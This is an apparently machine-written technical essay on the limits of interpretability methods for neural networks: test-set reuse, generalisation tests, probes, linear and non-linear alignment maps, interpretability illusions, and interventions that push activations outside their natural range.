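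The damage is greater when researchers use the test set to decide what to build next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new cases. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. A classifier that combined the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set.

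By chance alone, the correlations in the held-out set have a standard deviation of 0.01. Those that pass the threshold of one standard deviation average about 0.015 in the chosen direction. The classifier adds up these small chance correlations across 500 attributes, which gives an average push towards the right label of about 7.6, against random variation of about 22.4. This corresponds to an accuracy of 63 per cent.

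An interpretability researcher would do something similar by picking the neurons or directions that score best on the test set and then reporting their combined score on it. Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure that limits how much the analyst learns about the held-out data. She submits each idea, and if its training and held-out scores roughly agree, she learns only that they do. If they don't, she receives the held-out score with random noise added.

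There is some evidence that ordinary reuse is less harmful than this simulation suggests. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that popular machine learning benchmarks have stayed useful despite years of heavy reuse. They attribute this to similar predictions among the models people try, and prove that such similarity reduces overfitting. If two models get nearly the same cases right, luck in the test set affects their scores similarly, so choosing the higher-scoring model inflates the score less. Alignment maps with near-perfect scores must also agree on nearly every test case, so similarity probably reduces overfitting for them too.

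A fresh test set would correct an inflated score, but searching also makes the method more flexible, and new data would not undo that. A researcher who tries a rotation, then a small RevNet and then a large one, stopping when something fits, has in effect searched all three families. Even if the final map scores just as well on new data, the researcher should judge the result by how easily the whole search could have succeeded on a network without the structure.

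## When does a harder generalisation test expose a spurious finding?

Sutter and colleagues repeated their indirect object experiment using one set of names to train the maps and a non-overlapping set to test them. They fitted linear and non-linear maps at layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, both with random weights and after full training.

Even the non-linear map could not align the random network with the algorithm when the test sentences used new names, although non-linear maps had scored close to 100 per cent on that network when training and test sentences shared names. On the trained network, the non-linear map's IIA was still perfect with new names, and the linear map's was "reasonably high". Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction, because a map that works only on names it was trained on may have memorised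 patterns instead of revealing how the network works.

This is probably because a random network gives each name an arbitrary code. A map can learn the codes of the training names, as the invented table of names did in the previous section, but this doesn't help with names outside the training set. A trained network has learned to treat names alike, so it probably carries some signal for the ABAB pattern that doesn't depend on which names appear.

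However, new values don't always make a test hard. In the equality task practically every test object was new too, yet a non-linear map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a random network. This is probably because the objects' numbers come from a narrow range around zero, which the training interventions fill fairly densely, so a map can learn a rule that also works between the values it was fitted to. Names, by contrast, are separate symbols, and the codes for "Juana" and "Kristi" don't help a map predict the code for "Pedro". A comparable test for the equality task would fit the map on numbers below zero and test it on numbers above zero.

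### What can change between fitting and testing

A researcher can make a generalisation test harder by changing the input values, the form of the sentences, the task or the network itself. Each change can expose a different kind of shortcut.

A method that has memorised the old input values may fail on new ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) separates the values that determine the right answer from background conditions that should not affect it. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The price and the bounds determine the answer, and the currency symbol is background. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign still lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 96 to 91 per cent, and adding typos lowered it to 80.

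Changing the form of a sentence can separate two properties that occurred together in the training data. For example, a truth probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" might learn to treat familiar word pairs as a sign of truth. "Paris is not in France" contains the same pair but is false. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found truth probes failing on negations like this, and that Marks and Tegmark suspected that such probes track features that merely correlate with truth.

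Changing the task alters many things at once, so a pass is more impressive but a failure is harder to explain. A change of setting can be difficult even when the task stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on language models perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, and notes that these are also difficult for the models themselves.

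Changing the network is more complicated. Two training runs usually arrange their activations differently, so a map fitted to one network will not normally work on another, and the researcher has to fit a new one. She then tests whether the procedure finds the same algorithm again, but repeated success is weak evidence if the procedure can supply the algorithm itself each time. If she changes the network only slightly, for instance by training it a little further, she can keep the old map, which better tests whether the map follows something the network uses.

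### Two ways to be misled

A shifted test cannot expose a method that has learned the general rule. For example, suppose a network copies two whole numbers, x₁ and x₂, into its hidden layer and outputs their sum. A probe can decide whether they are equal by computing

$$|x_1 - x_2| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

and checking whether the result is below 0.5. If someone fits this probe on numbers up to 100, it will also work on numbers in the thousands. The network never compares anything, but the probe passes every test of this kind because its rule is correct.

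The opposite mistake is to reject a genuine finding because it fails on new inputs. A network might compare short strings letter by letter but compare long strings only by length. If a researcher correctly describes how the network compares short strings, her description will fail on long ones. That failure shows that the description doesn't extend to long strings, but it is still true of short ones.

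The network may also keep the information but encode it differently. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that use a language model's activations to estimate whether its answers are correct. A two-dimensional picture of the activations partly separated correct from incorrect answers when the researchers fitted it on data like the test data. The separation weakened when they left the test dataset out of the fitting data, and largely collapsed when they fitted the picture on a different task. But linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still perform well, so the information was still there but its relation to the activations had changed.

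When a probe fails on new inputs, it is therefore useful to refit it on them. If the refitted probe also fails, the information may be missing or too hard to extract. If it succeeds, the old probe may just have been using the wrong directions. Refitting is less useful for a very flexible probe, because the probe can learn the task itself from the new data. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information on the new inputs. Testing that requires an intervention.

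### How much a pass is worth

How strongly a pass supports a finding depends on how likely the method is to pass in each case:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{spurious})}.$$

The probabilities in the table are invented. The weaker method could be a rotation, and the stronger one a large RevNet.

| Method | Passes if genuine | Passes if spurious | Ratio after a pass | Ratio after a failure |
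|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Stronger | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If we initially consider "genuine" and "spurious" equally likely, a pass raises the probability of "genuine" to 86 per cent with the weaker method but only to 55 per cent with the stronger one. A failure lowers it to 31 per cent with the weaker method but only to 44 per cent with the stronger one, so both results are less informative with the stronger method.

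It's reasonable to expect a stronger method to find more of the genuine structure too. If it raised the chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9 for genuine findings, the ratio after a pass would be 1.8, which is better than 1.2 but far below 6. *Parasite Features* describes the same trade-off for alignment maps, but recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check for spurious causal pathways.

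Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the stronger method passes half the time on spurious findings because it has learned the general rule in those cases. It will then pass a second shifted test too, so its chance of passing both is still 0.5. If a genuine finding has a 0.6 chance of passing the first test and, having passed it, a 0.8 chance of passing the second, its chance of passing both is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Two passes are then about equally likely whether the finding is genuine or spurious. For the weaker method, the ratios would multiply to 36 only if its results on the two tests were independent, which is unlikely when both tests target the same shortcut.

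In the names experiment, the non-linear map passed on both the random and the trained network when the training and test data shared names, so a pass hardly distinguished the two networks. When the test used new names, the map passed only on the trained network. New names clearly made the test more informative, but one task and one model size are not enough to estimate by how much.

### Testing where the network is wrong

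Inputs that the network gets wrong can distinguish a method that has learned the task from one that reads the network's own answer, even if the two methods agree on all other inputs. On these inputs, the first method should predict the right answer and the second should predict the network's wrong one.

For example, suppose a network checks whether two whole numbers between 1 and 100 are equal, and its activation contains both numbers and a neuron that records its answer. The network also answers "equal" whenever both numbers end in 7, as with 17 and 47. One probe copies the answer neuron, and another ignores it and compares the numbers correctly.

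If half the test pairs are equal and the other half are random unequal pairs, fewer than one pair in 200 triggers the fault. The comparing probe matches the network's answers on about 99.5 per cent of pairs, against 100 per cent for the copying probe. On the pairs that trigger the fault, the comparing probe scores zero and the copying probe still scores 100 per cent. A test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 45 such pairs. By the formula in the previous section, the margin of error for 45 cases is about 20 percentage points, which is large but much smaller than the 100-point difference between the probes.

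It is better to fit the probe on pairs the network gets right and save the network's mistakes for the test. If the training data include pairs the network gets wrong, training on correct labels rewards the probe for ignoring the verdict neuron, and training on the network's own answers can let a flexible probe learn the fault.

The same idea works with interchange interventions. The researcher uses 17 and 47, which the network wrongly judges equal, as the source and transfers the coordinates that supposedly encode the verdict. The base run should continue as if the source numbers were equal if those coordinates encode the network's own verdict, but as if they were different if the alignment map makes the comparison itself. IIA normally counts the second result as the success, because it scores the run against the algorithm being tested, which always compares the numbers correctly.

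A probe that gives the correct answer where the network gives a wrong one may still be reading the network accurately, because the network may compute the variable correctly and then go wrong in a later layer. So if a probe predicts the network's particular mistakes without having been fitted to them, that is strong evidence for the probe, but failing to predict them is much weaker evidence against it.

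*Legible Failures* (2026) studies mistakes of this kind in tasks where a language model must track which details in its prompt belong together. When a probe's answer, read from the activations, differed from the model's output, the researchers pushed the activation towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy on all eight models, even though the procedure was not given the correct answer. This fits the idea that the models had the right pairing available and failed to use it. But accuracy would also have risen if the probe had computed the pairing from simpler information in the activations and the intervention had then supplied it to the model.

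The probe in *Legible Failures* also passed tests on shifted data. The researchers fitted it once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe's advantage over the model's own confidence was positive on all six models tested, with a mean of 0.100. For one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the advantage was negative elsewhere in the same set of tests. Passing these tests makes it less likely that the probe depends on particular words, but doesn't show whether the model or the probe works out the pairing.

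### Simplified models and replacement parts

Comparing a description with the network's own behaviour also matters when the description is a simplified copy of the network. Researchers often reduce activations to a few dimensions and treat the pattern they find there as an account of the original network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this practice on small transformers they had trained to match nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep.

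The original models were perfect on bracket patterns from their training data and nearly perfect on new patterns of the same depth. On deeper nesting they scored about 75 per cent. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the second layer attends to. With four dimensions, the simplified model nearly always matched the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. A version with eight dimensions did poorly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

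Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer differences that the network needs on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small demonstration of how this can happen. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), a network could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

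Another simplification failed in the opposite direction, by making the network slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the bracket with the highest attention score, instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original well except on these deeper cases, where it avoided some of the original's mistakes. A researcher who scored it against the right answers might have taken this as a success, but it was a mismatch with the original network's predictions.

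They also found that a test can look harder without being harder for the method. They trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that seems to help copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. But the match was not noticeably worse on more deeply nested Java code. In code written by people, the type of bracket also depends on other parts of the context, so a model can often predict it without tracking the nesting precisely.

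Friedman and colleagues' simplified copies gave different answers on new inputs. A replacement can also give nearly the right answers by a different mechanism, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows. He studies transcoders, which replace a layer with a set of features that take the layer's input and predict its output, usually with only a few features active at once. His original network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

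$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On ordinary random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these parts. Olah then made one input p appear 5 per cent of the time, with a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a special feature for it,

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which responds to p and produces the correct output for p. The original network has no special treatment of p. The transcoder gains from having one because its training penalises active features, and one feature for p is cheaper than three separate ones.

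For example, suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. At p, the special feature contributes 1 to each of the first three outputs. If the third input falls from 1 to 0.5, the feature's contribution to all three outputs falls to 0.5, whereas in the original network only the third output would fall. Unless other features make up the difference, the transcoder's first two outputs are then wrong. Ordinary held-out data would rarely reveal this, because they contain p many times but hardly any inputs close to it.

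A useful shifted test here would therefore change one input at a time around familiar examples. Olah builds a similar comparison into training. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. He penalises the difference between the Jacobians of the layer and its transcoder, which he estimates cheaply from random directions v:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{layer}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2.$$

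This removed the special feature in the toy model but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. He adds that transcoders can get around the penalty, and that a perfect match may not be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons. The example shows that a replacement can have low error on its usual data for the wrong reasons, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

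### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a finding describes something the network uses, it should help predict when the network will go wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks with two distribution shifts each. For each task, they used DAS to locate a variable, using familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. They then tried to predict which of the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct.

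Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the located variable's value from the new input and inserts it into runs on several familiar inputs. If the model computed the variable in its usual way, the inserted value should have its usual effect on those runs. An erratic effect suggests that the model's answer to the new input is unreliable.

The table gives some of their results for two tasks. Each score is the chance that a random correct answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The names task is indirect object identification, and its shift uses names from another language.

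| Predictor | Prices, usual | Prices, new currency | Names, usual | Names, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the located variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe on the last token did better than counterfactual simulation on ordinary price questions, but much worse after the change of currency. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifts. But with longer prompts in a task where the model is told to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter, counterfactual simulation scored 0.860, compared with 0.931 for the model's confidence in its answer.

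These results are good evidence that variables with a causal role can be more useful under shift than patterns that only correlate with correct answers. They are weaker evidence that the located variable belongs to the network, because a map that had learned to solve the task could insert the right value for every new input. Comparing the result with the network's own answer would then reveal every mistake and give a perfect score. This seems unlikely for the names task, because DAS uses only a linear subspace there and even a non-linear map failed on a random network with new names. A stricter test would use questions with many possible answers and require the method to predict which wrong answer the model will give, since a map that had only learned the task would keep predicting the right one.

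Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the same methods to programming. They asked two models to write programs and then judge, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. They used DAS to search for a six-dimensional subspace that controlled this verdict, using only programs on which the model's verdict was right. They then predicted when the verdict could be trusted, including on programs in a different language from the training examples.

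For Qwen3-Coder-30B, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.761 to 0.668 (on the table's scale) when the programming language changed, while the score of a probe restricted to the located subspace fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. Random subspaces of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61 under shift, so the low number of dimensions doesn't explain this. But on gpt-oss-20b, no causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. And when the researchers trained on one collection of programming problems, LiveCodeBench, and tested on another, BigCodeBench, all the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, worse than the model's own confidence.

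IIA was a poor guide to how well a subspace would predict correct verdicts. In three of the layers that Campos and colleagues tested in gpt-oss-20b, swapping the located subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90 per cent of the time, but a probe on it predicted correct verdicts no better than one on a random subspace. Two earlier layers gave better predictions, although their IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues had found a milder mismatch. Higher IIA usually went with better predictions in their experiments, but the relation disappeared when IIA was near 100 per cent, and some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes badly. They suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

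Campos and colleagues also tested the successful predictor for Qwen3-Coder by comparing only programs written for the same problem. Its score under a change of programming language then fell to about 0.62, no better than the ordinary probe's. Its advantage had come mainly from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. The kind of problem stays the same whether the solution is in Python or Java, so the predictor could do well on a new language by responding to that.

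## Do restrictions on the alignment map solve the problem?

Restricting the alignment map can block the construction behind Theorem 1, but no restriction proposed so far guarantees that only the right algorithm will fit. The construction starts with a coding step, which gives each activation a code so that every coordinate identifies the input. A placing step then chooses an activation for each mixture of codes, so that the later layers output what the algorithm predicts. Researchers can interfere with these steps by allowing only linear maps, limiting the map's complexity, or keeping interventions close to the network's usual activations.

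### What linearity rules out

Restricting the alignment map to linear maps still allows the coding step. If w is a random direction, the weighted sum w·h almost certainly takes a different value for each activation h in a countable set. Each coordinate of a random rotation therefore identifies the input, and a lookup table could recover any variable from that coordinate.

The placing step fails because a linear map gives no freedom over where the mixtures go. Swapping a block of rotated coordinates produces

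$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where P projects onto the directions that make up the block. Once P is fixed, this formula determines the result for every base and source. In a layer of 16 neurons, choosing a block of eight coordinates amounts to choosing 64 numbers, and the same 64 numbers have to work for every intervention. An unrestricted map can have a separate table entry for each one.

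Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover linear maps, but this doesn't prove that a linear match is correct. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm still scored above chance with simple maps.

There is still a reasonable case for linear maps. A network's next step is often to multiply an activation by a matrix, which can extract a linear direction directly. Linear maps also identified the right algorithm in both of those purpose-built networks, and their scores on Pythia roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

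A rotation can miss information that the network encodes in another way. Sutter and colleagues review several findings of this kind. White and colleagues (2021) found that a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure better than a linear one with the same number of parameters, so extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Csordás and colleagues (2024), whose "onion" representations came up earlier, concluded that recurrent networks use non-linear representations to store sequences. For example, suppose a network stores two digits in a single number, 10t₁ + t₂. Both digits lie along the same direction at different scales, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate.

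Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. This is weaker evidence against linear maps than it may seem, because a circle lies in a plane. A rotation can isolate that plane, and swapping both coordinates in the plane replaces one day with another. Swapping only one usually gives a point off the circle, which doesn't represent any day. Olah and Jermyn have argued that the linear representation hypothesis is about how features add and scale, and that it allows a feature to have several dimensions.

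Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which can cause more trouble. As a simplified example, suppose a model represents the number n by

$$\big(n,\; \cos(2\pi n/10),\; \sin(2\pi n/10)\big).$$

The last digit determines the angle, and the whole number determines the height. A rotation can transfer the whole number by swapping all three coordinates. But if the algorithm has separate variables for tens and units, no rotation of these coordinates gives the tens digit a coordinate of its own, because the height changes with the units too. Combining the angle from 52 with the height from 37 gives a point that represents no number, whereas the algorithm expects 32.

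### Linear methods can mislead too

A linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose a researcher has d + 1 activations in d dimensions and they are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. Label each activation yᵢ = 1 or −1. The probe needs weights w and a constant b such that

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$$

for every activation. That makes d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. A linear probe on BERT's 768 numbers can therefore fit any labelling of 769 such activations, including a random one.

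Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many labellings a hyperplane can realise when there are more points. For N points in general position, the number is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For the four corners of a square, this gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except XOR and its negation. When N is 2(d + 1), which for BERT is 1,538 examples, hyperplanes can realise exactly half of all labellings.

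A perfect linear fit to a few hundred examples means very little. A held-out test exposes a fit to random labels, but not the separate problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

Their illusion needs a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The disconnected direction has different values for the source and the base, but the later layers ignore it. The dormant direction can change the output, but normally has the same value for both inputs. Swapping along either direction alone does nothing. But a search such as DAS can find the diagonal between them,

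$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

Suppose an activation has only these two coordinates, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the second, dormant coordinate. Swapping along the diagonal adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The difference in the disconnected coordinate has changed the dormant one from 0 to 1, so the output changes as it would if the model used the diagonal direction. The same happens on held-out inputs as long as the disconnected coordinate still distinguishes them.

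Transformers have many disconnected directions because their feed-forward (MLP) blocks expand a vector into a wider hidden layer and then project it back down, and this projection must send many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that an MLP layer is likely to contain an illusory direction whenever it lies between two components that pass a feature along. On indirect object identification, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

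They also found a direction that does encode the positions in a place the earlier work had suggested, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its result.

The illusion may also explain why rank-one edits, which are simple changes to a layer's weights, can change facts in a language model even in layers that don't store them, as Hase and colleagues observed. Makelov and colleagues show that intervening along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit. Such an edit can change the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway.

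How far the illusion can go depends on the kind of linear map. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can move the dormant coordinate by at most half the difference in the disconnected one. A linear map that need not preserve angles can read along the disconnected direction and write along

$$v_{\text{disconnected}} + c\,v_{\text{dormant}}$$

for any c, so it can push the dormant coordinate as far as it likes. The map that found a carried 1 in Llama-3.1 8B had this extra freedom in two coordinates. "Linear" therefore covers restrictions of quite different strength.

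### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A researcher looking for illusions could then reject findings that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

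A network with two neurons gives the objection some force. Suppose the first neuron copies the input x, the second holds −x, and the output is their sum. "The first neuron stores x, and the output adds it to the second neuron" is a correct description, and interventions on the first neuron have the predicted effects. But the direction of the first neuron is

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac12(1, -1) + \tfrac12(1, 1).$$

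The two neurons always cancel, so their activations vary with x only along the direction (1, −1), which has no effect on the sum. The direction (1, 1) does affect the sum, but the activations never vary along it. The correct description therefore qualifies as an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues accept that a model could contain some cancelling pairs, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would. Their case therefore rests on more than the definition. For the direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, they also have Wang and colleagues' separate evidence that the layer hardly matters, so their reading is more convincing for this example than for illusions in general.

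*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes another argument from Wu and colleagues, that explanations found by DAS still let people predict and manipulate the model. On this reading, the two sides want different things from an explanation. A dormant pathway is useful to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses a name.

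### Limited complexity and the non-linear representation dilemma

A researcher who suspects non-linear encoding could allow non-linear maps but limit their capacity. This blocks both steps of the construction once there are enough interventions, because a small map cannot store a separate code for every input or a separate destination for every mixture. The RevNet that failed on the x₁-copying algorithm probably had too little capacity.

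The limit does not stop a map from learning a short general rule, such as how to compare two objects. To prevent that, the map would have to be too weak to compute the variable but strong enough to read a non-linear encoding of it. Nobody knows in advance how strong such a map should be, or whether one exists for a given network, since reading the encoding may be harder than computing the variable from scratch.

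One response is to train maps of increasing capacity and plot IIA against capacity. The table shows invented scores for two algorithms on the same network.

| Map | Complexity C | IIA for Algorithm 1 (%) | IIA for Algorithm 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Small RevNet | 1 | 92 | 97 |
| Large RevNet | 2 | 99 | 99 |

Algorithm 1 fits better with the linear map, Algorithm 2 fits better with the small RevNet, and the large RevNet fits both equally well. The curves would be the same whether the network uses Algorithm 2 and encodes its variable non-linearly, or uses Algorithm 1 and the small RevNet has learned to compute Algorithm 2's variable.

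Charging the map for its complexity doesn't settle the matter. Suppose we give each algorithm the best value of

$$\text{IIA} - \lambda C$$

that it reaches with any of the three maps. If λ is below 2 points, the algorithms tie. Between 2 and 7 points Algorithm 2 wins, and above 7 points Algorithm 1 wins. The result also depends on the scale for C, which could count layers, parameters or bits. Description-length and Pareto probing ran into the same choice.

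Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers insist on linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. If they drop that requirement, they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The linear assumption is also hard to test with these methods, because using any kind of map means assuming something about the encoding. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing results across different kinds of map and deciding case by case. They consider a linear map sensible if there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, the researcher may have to examine the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. This is decent advice, but researchers need a reason to expect linear features that doesn't depend on the map's own high score.

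### Keeping interventions near natural activations

The XOR construction set the network's activations to values such as (10, 1) and (−10, 1), which no input produces. Requiring every intervention to end at an activation that some input produces would block this step, but an unrestricted map could still match both algorithms in another way.

In the XOR network, each of the four activations comes from a different input (a, b), so we can use the input as the code. Algorithm 1 takes the first coordinate as its variable, and Algorithm 2 takes the second. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), a swap under Algorithm 1 gives the code (1, 0). The inverse map turns this into the activation that the input (1, 0) normally produces, and the network outputs 1, as predicted. Under Algorithm 2, the swap gives (0, 1), whose usual activation also makes the network output 1. Both algorithms score 16 out of 16,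 and every swap results in an activation that the network normally produces.

The map recovers the input from the activation, edits the input, and computes the activation for the edited input. This also works for the algorithm that copies x₁, provided that the network solves the task and could receive every edited input. So requiring activations to be natural does not solve the problem if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

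Unnatural activations are a real concern for linear maps, which cannot use this trick freely. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily such activations arise in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), taking the first coordinate from the source gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually leads outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

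They also measured the effect for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many coordinates each variable needs. In each case, the distance between the natural and intervened activations was greater than the distance within the natural activations alone.

#### When an unnatural activation matters

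Moving an activation outside its natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 doesn't affect the result. Or suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate that is usually 2 for one group of inputs and 5 for another. Swapping a 2 for a 5 may create a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same.

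The harmful cases involve parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers feeding into three ReLU units, where a positive total output means class A and zero means class B. The activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which changes the class to A as expected. But the positive total comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural activation, so the intervention works through a pathway the network never normally uses.

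Such a pathway can also cause trouble later. When Grant and colleagues add a further layer and a context value, the intervened network still answers A while the context value is below 0.75, but above that it switches to a third class, C. With natural activations, the network never answers C while the context value is below 1. A researcher who tested only small context values would miss the problem.

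A check for unnatural activations could also catch the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, because the dormant coordinate was 0 for both inputs and became 1 after the swap.

#### Penalising the distance

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty to DAS. For each intervention, they collect natural activations from inputs for which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the intervention is supposed to produce. The average of these activations, h_CL, serves as a target for the intervened activation ĥ:

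$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}.$$

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full loss adds this penalty, weighted by ε, to the ordinary DAS loss. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the intervened activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

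A second experiment tested whether this helps with unfamiliar cases. Grant and colleagues made artificial activations for ten classes in a two-by-five grid, with 16 extra dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to classify them. They then trained linear maps with either the usual loss or a version of the penalty that applies only to the variables' own coordinates. Both types of map had an IIA above 99 per cent on classes left out of the training data, but the distance from the natural distribution was 0.032 with the usual loss and 0.007 with the penalty.

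They next fitted maps on one cluster of classes and tested them on another, where the maps trained with the penalty did better. Across the runs, the distance measured in training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new cluster, and larger distances went with lower scores. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built the two relevant features into the data. The experiment suggests that natural interventions transfer better when the map is trained to find the right variables, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would expose a wrong algorithm.

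Averages are also imperfect targets. In the example with the silent unit, the average of the two activations for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero for this average, so the network would classify it as B. Similarly, the average of several points on a circle falls inside the circle. An average works best when the activations for each combination of values form a compact cluster.

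Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty treats harmless and harmful changes alike, and that a smaller distance reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the network from its natural activations, and test the same interventions in different contexts. Both take little effort compared with training the map, though nobody can test every context.

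### How many explanations remain?

Even very simple maps can allow many different explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations instead of searching for one by gradient descent. Their maps matched variables to individual neurons or groups of neurons, without rotation.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. The researchers listed its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to match each algorithm's variables to neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100 per cent, some for each algorithm.

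The problem grew with network size. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms, when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its subnetworks.

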